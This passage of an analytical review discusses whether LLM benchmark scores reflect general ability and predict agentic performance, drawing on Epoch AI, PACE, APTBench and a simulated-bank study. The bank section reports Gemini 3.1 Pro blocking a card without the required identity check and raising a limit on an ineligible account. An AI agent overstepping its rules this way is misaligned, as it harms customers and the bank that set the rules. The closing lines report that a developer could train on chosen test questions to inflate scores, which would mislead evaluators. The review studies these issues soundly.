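Like the theories of the human general factor, the two explanations predict nearly the same correlations. Suppose three companies spend 10, 20 and 30 million dollars on training their models in mathematics, and each spends the same amount again on practice with long tasks. If each score rises in proportion to the spending on that skill alone, the two scores will correlate perfectly. If a fourth company spent everything on mathematics, the correlation would no longer be perfect.

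Both views have precedents in earlier AI systems. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else, while early language models learned many different language tasks just from predicting text. Epoch AI treats Claude's results as weak evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training environments for particular industries, which would be less necessary if skills transferred easily, although they might do so even if transfer were good.

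A better test would be whether a benchmark unlike anything in the training data also correlates with the first component. This is hard to do because outsiders don't know what the training data contain. Researchers also pay more attention to new benchmarks on which the best models do badly, so the benchmarks they study are not a fair sample.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude models' general scores on Epoch's capabilities index with separate scores for software and mathematics. Most generations of Claude did better at software than their general scores would suggest, and worse at mathematics. The advantage in software remains, but the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within one point of their general scores, on an index where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150.

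The gap may have narrowed because Anthropic trained its models more on mathematics, or because the general ability behind their programming carried over. In either case, a profile from 2025 is a poor guide to later models.

### Four abilities instead of one

One score per model works badly once people are included. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles easily but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, and many models show the reverse. In September 2026, other researchers therefore extended Epoch AI's index to four abilities and added groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers. Their formula for an expected score is

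c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)

where c is the score from guessing, the θs are the test-taker's abilities, the a's are how much each ability counts on that benchmark, b is the benchmark's difficulty and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1.

The researchers named the four abilities fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and answering older question sets. FrontierMath depends mainly on scientific knowledge and reasoning, while long practical tasks depend mainly on agentic capabilities, so this analysis also separates advanced mathematics from carrying out tasks. Using four abilities predicted left-out scores much better than using one.

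The data are very thin, though, with scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, or about six scores for the average test-taker. Repeated runs of the analysis found different sets of abilities until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. All ten runs then found the same four abilities, but four of the runs placed the human groups much lower on agentic capabilities than the other six did. Both versions fit the scores equally well, so the analysis can't show how models compare with people on long tasks.

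### What the general dimension measures

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains two requirements from psychology. Two mathematics tests should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and more strongly than either does with a geography test (discriminant validity). If every test correlates equally with every other, the scores are not evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

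Epoch AI found a correlation of 0.79 between benchmark scores in the same category, which is strong, but the correlation between categories was not much lower, at 0.68. By this measure, a high score in mathematics is evidence that a model is good in general, and only slightly better evidence that it is good at mathematics in particular.

"Good in general" may in turn mean little more than "large". Kearns argues that when researchers apply factor analysis to language models, the dominant factor is often a stand-in for model size. Size affects nearly every score, and human populations have nothing comparable. Controlling for size can change a correlation greatly. Suppose mathematics and long-task scores correlate 0.73 with each other, and both correlate 0.8 with size. Among models of the same size, the correlation would be

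(0.73 − 0.8 × 0.8) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.8²)) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 0.25

Somebody choosing between a large model and a small one can rely on the 0.73, but the mathematics score would be little help in choosing between two models of the same size.

It is less clear how well size explains the general factor. Kearns reviews a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models, in which one factor accounted for 66% of the variance in test scores, but size explained only 25% of the differences in that factor. In a study by Burnell and colleagues of 29 models, the factor that explained most of the shared variance correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of size, which means that the logarithm of size explained about 49% of the differences in that factor. The number of connections is also an incomplete measure of scale, because developers can train a small model on much more data.

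Kearns proposes a model in which size affects abilities, which in turn affect scores. The model removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on left-out tests better than the existing method based on scaling laws. The data come from a public leaderboard of short tests, so they do not show what happens to the link between test ability and execution.

Language models also differ from the random samples of people that these statistics assume. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. The range of models also changes quickly, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo expected for machines in general.

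### Tests before the final stages of training

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found almost no link between a dozen well-known models' test scores after pre-training and the finished versions' scores on practical tasks. Most of the correlations between general and practical benchmarks were negative. Six models with nearly the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but fixed software about as well as two models that scored above 92.

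Range restriction, which also affects studies of employees, is part of the explanation. Most of the models scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU and GSM8K. If the spread of their scores is 0.3 times that of all models, the formula used in studies of employees reduces a correlation of 0.73 to 0.31. Range restriction would not make a positive correlation negative, but with so few models, chance could easily make a weak one negative. The models also went through further training between the two measurements, and some developers probably included much more practice with tools than others.

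Qin and colleagues then wrote their own questions based on successful attempts at practical tasks. In one type, the model sees the first steps of a software repair and picks the best next step. The right answer might be to rerun a script to check that the bug is gone, and the wrong options are later steps from the same repair. Scores on these questions correlated strongly with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

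The comparison favours the new questions in two ways. Several models included in the first set of correlations are missing from the second. Some of the new questions also come from another part of SWE-bench, so they closely resemble the tasks they are meant to predict.

Models of similar size scored very differently on the new questions. Qwen3-4B averaged 38.8 on the software part, while SmolLM3-3B averaged 24.3. Qin and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to whether developers included material suited to agents in the pre-training data. If they are right, the gaps support the contingent view.

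### Predicting from a hundred chosen questions

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, got much better predictions by choosing individual questions. They started with about 44,000 questions from 19 benchmarks that do not require an agent, covering subjects such as reasoning, coding, planning and the use of tools. They had 14 leading models and four agentic benchmarks: GAIA, which requires research on the web, and three on software. For each agentic benchmark, they did the following:

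1. Leave out one model.
2. Choose 100 questions, mainly those whose results best match the other 13 models' scores on the agentic benchmark.
3. Fit a regression that turns the answers to these questions into an agentic score.
4. Use it to predict the left-out model's score, then repeat with each of the other models.

The predictions were off by 3.8 points on average, with errors ranging from 2.1 on SWE-bench Verified to 5.8 on GAIA. The method correctly predicted which of two models would do better 84% of the time. Getting equally good estimates by running a sample of the agentic tasks costs roughly 100 times as much.

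An error of 3.8 points is small only if the models differ by much more than that. Song and colleagues also tested a rival method, which was off by 7.5 points at a setting where its predictions had no correlation with the models' real order. The chosen questions therefore removed about half the error of an uninformed guess. On SWE-bench Verified, where the error was smallest, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was only 0.61, presumably because the models' scores were close together.

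Of the 100 questions the method chose for the benchmark on writing software tests, 56 came from PlanBench, the collection of block-stacking and similar problems, as did 37 of the 100 for GAIA. This suggests that planning in small puzzles and performance on long tasks are correlated across models. But 63 of the 100 for SWE-bench Verified came, surprisingly, from visual puzzles and tests of reading web pages, although that benchmark contains no pictures. With thousands of questions and 13 models, many questions will match the models' order on a benchmark for reasons unrelated to the skill it tests. The predictions for left-out models show that the chosen set as a whole is informative, but not that fixing software requires visual reasoning.

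With only 25 questions, the average error was 4.0 points. One likely reason is that the questions mostly measure how good a model is overall, which takes few questions to estimate.

### Predicting behaviour at a bank

In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models as customer service agents at a simulated bank. Each model handled about 97 requests, such as blocking a stolen card, and had to follow the bank's rules on identity checks and permissions. The researchers gave each model seven test scores, including scores for knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. They also used an automated annotator to score seven kinds of behaviour in the recorded conversations.

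To check a prediction, they left out all the models from one company, fitted a regression to the others and predicted the ones they had left out. Their measure of success is

1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

The reward reflects how well a model completed its tasks. Guessing the average reward for every model gave a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 10.40 points, while predicting the reward from the test profile gave 8.18. The test profile therefore explained 38% of the variance (1 − (8.18/10.40)²). The behaviour scores explained 70%, and the two together explained 73%.

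The 70% is less impressive than it looks, because the behaviour and the reward come from the same conversations. A model that blocks the wrong card scores low on behaviour and also fails the task. A fairer comparison would use behaviour on one set of tasks to predict the reward on another.

Test profiles predicted some kinds of behaviour better than others:

| Behaviour | Variance explained by test profile | Range of the models' scores |
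|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next action | 44% | 34 to 60 |
| Planning the order of steps | 41% | 65 to 84 |
| Recovering from errors | 18% | 36 to 69 |
| Stopping, continuing or handing over at the right point | 15% | 30 to 50 |

The models were much better at putting steps in the right order than at stopping at the right time. Test scores were worst at predicting stopping and recovery from errors, possibly for different reasons. Guo and colleagues split the tasks into two groups and checked whether models that did better or worse than predicted on one group did so on the other. For stopping, these deviations correlated 0.65 between the groups, so the tests probably miss a consistent difference between the models. For recovery, the correlation was 0.01. Annotators can score recovery only after a model makes an error, so these scores are probably too noisy for any test to predict well.

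Fifteen models are also too few to estimate these percentages precisely. The test profile explained 37% of the variance in overall behaviour. That figure falls to 13% without MiniMax M3, which had by far the lowest scores on two of the seven tests, and rises to 56% without Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The 38% for reward is probably too high as well, because Guo and colleagues chose one setting of the regression after comparing several on these same models. When they chose it without using the models to be predicted, the average error of predictions from the test profile rose from 6.9 points to 7.8, which is not much better than the 8.5 from guessing the average.

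### Gemini 3.1 Pro

Based on its test profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest predicted score of the fifteen models for overall behaviour at the bank, at 68.5. Its actual score was 54.8, which is 13.7 points lower, and only MiniMax M3 did worse.

This same model solved more planning competition problems than any of Corrêa and colleagues' three planning programs. At the bank, it scored lower than predicted on all seven kinds of behaviour, including by 10 points on planning and by 17 points on keeping track of what was finished, pending or blocked.

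Guo and colleagues also had three models continue from the same points in earlier conversations. In one, a customer had reported a stolen card. Gemini permanently blocked the card without the required identity check in all three attempts, and again in all three when the instructions told it to check the requirements before acting. In another, it correctly raised the cash withdrawal limit on one account, then raised it on an account that did not qualify. Gemini broke a rule at least once at six of the 18 points, compared with three for GLM-5.2 and one for Claude Fable 5.

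The researchers had already looked at some of these conversations when they chose them, so the counts do not measure how often Gemini breaks rules in general. Some of its test scores also come from public results, which may have used different settings from the runs at the bank. Still, the shortfall extended beyond a few unlucky tasks, since the models' overall deviations from prediction correlated 0.80 between the two groups of tasks.

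All three Claude models scored 5 to 8 points higher than predicted. This fits Epoch AI's finding that Claude was better at practical tasks than expected from its general level, although the bank tests a different kind of work.

### Why the two predictions differ

An error of under 4 points and an explained variance of 38% are on different scales, so they do not necessarily conflict. Squaring the correlations that Song and colleagues report between predicted and actual scores gives a rough estimate of the share of variance explained. This estimate is generous because a correlation is not lowered by predictions that are consistently too high or too low.

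| | Four agentic benchmarks | Simulated bank |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 14 | 15 |
| Information used | 100 questions chosen for each benchmark | The same seven test scores for every prediction |
| Left out each time | One model | All models from one company |
| Average error | 3.8 points | 6.9 points |
| Average error without useful information | About 7.5 points | 8.5 points |
| Variance explained | Roughly 37% to 64% | 38% |

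The chosen questions still did better, most likely because the method selected them for each benchmark. The pool included questions on coding and tool use, but relatively few of them were selected. A broad profile averages each ability into one score, which can hide the questions on which good and bad agents differ.

Song and colleagues' prediction task was also easier, because 11 of their 14 models came from the same company as at least one other model in the set. When they left out Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, the regression still included data from Claude Opus 4.5. Guo and colleagues had no data from same-company models to draw on, so their result is a better guide to how well test scores predict the performance of a model from an unfamiliar company.

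The tasks also differ. A software repair has a definite result that tests can check, much like an exam problem, while a bank's agent has to follow rules about what it may do while completing a task. Three of Song and colleagues' four benchmarks involve software, and all four used the same agent software. Neither study included a project lasting weeks.

Such predictions also depend on developers not training models on the test questions. Song and colleagues warn that a developer who knew the 100 questions could train a model to answer them. This would raise the model's predicted score without improving its performance on the practical tasks.
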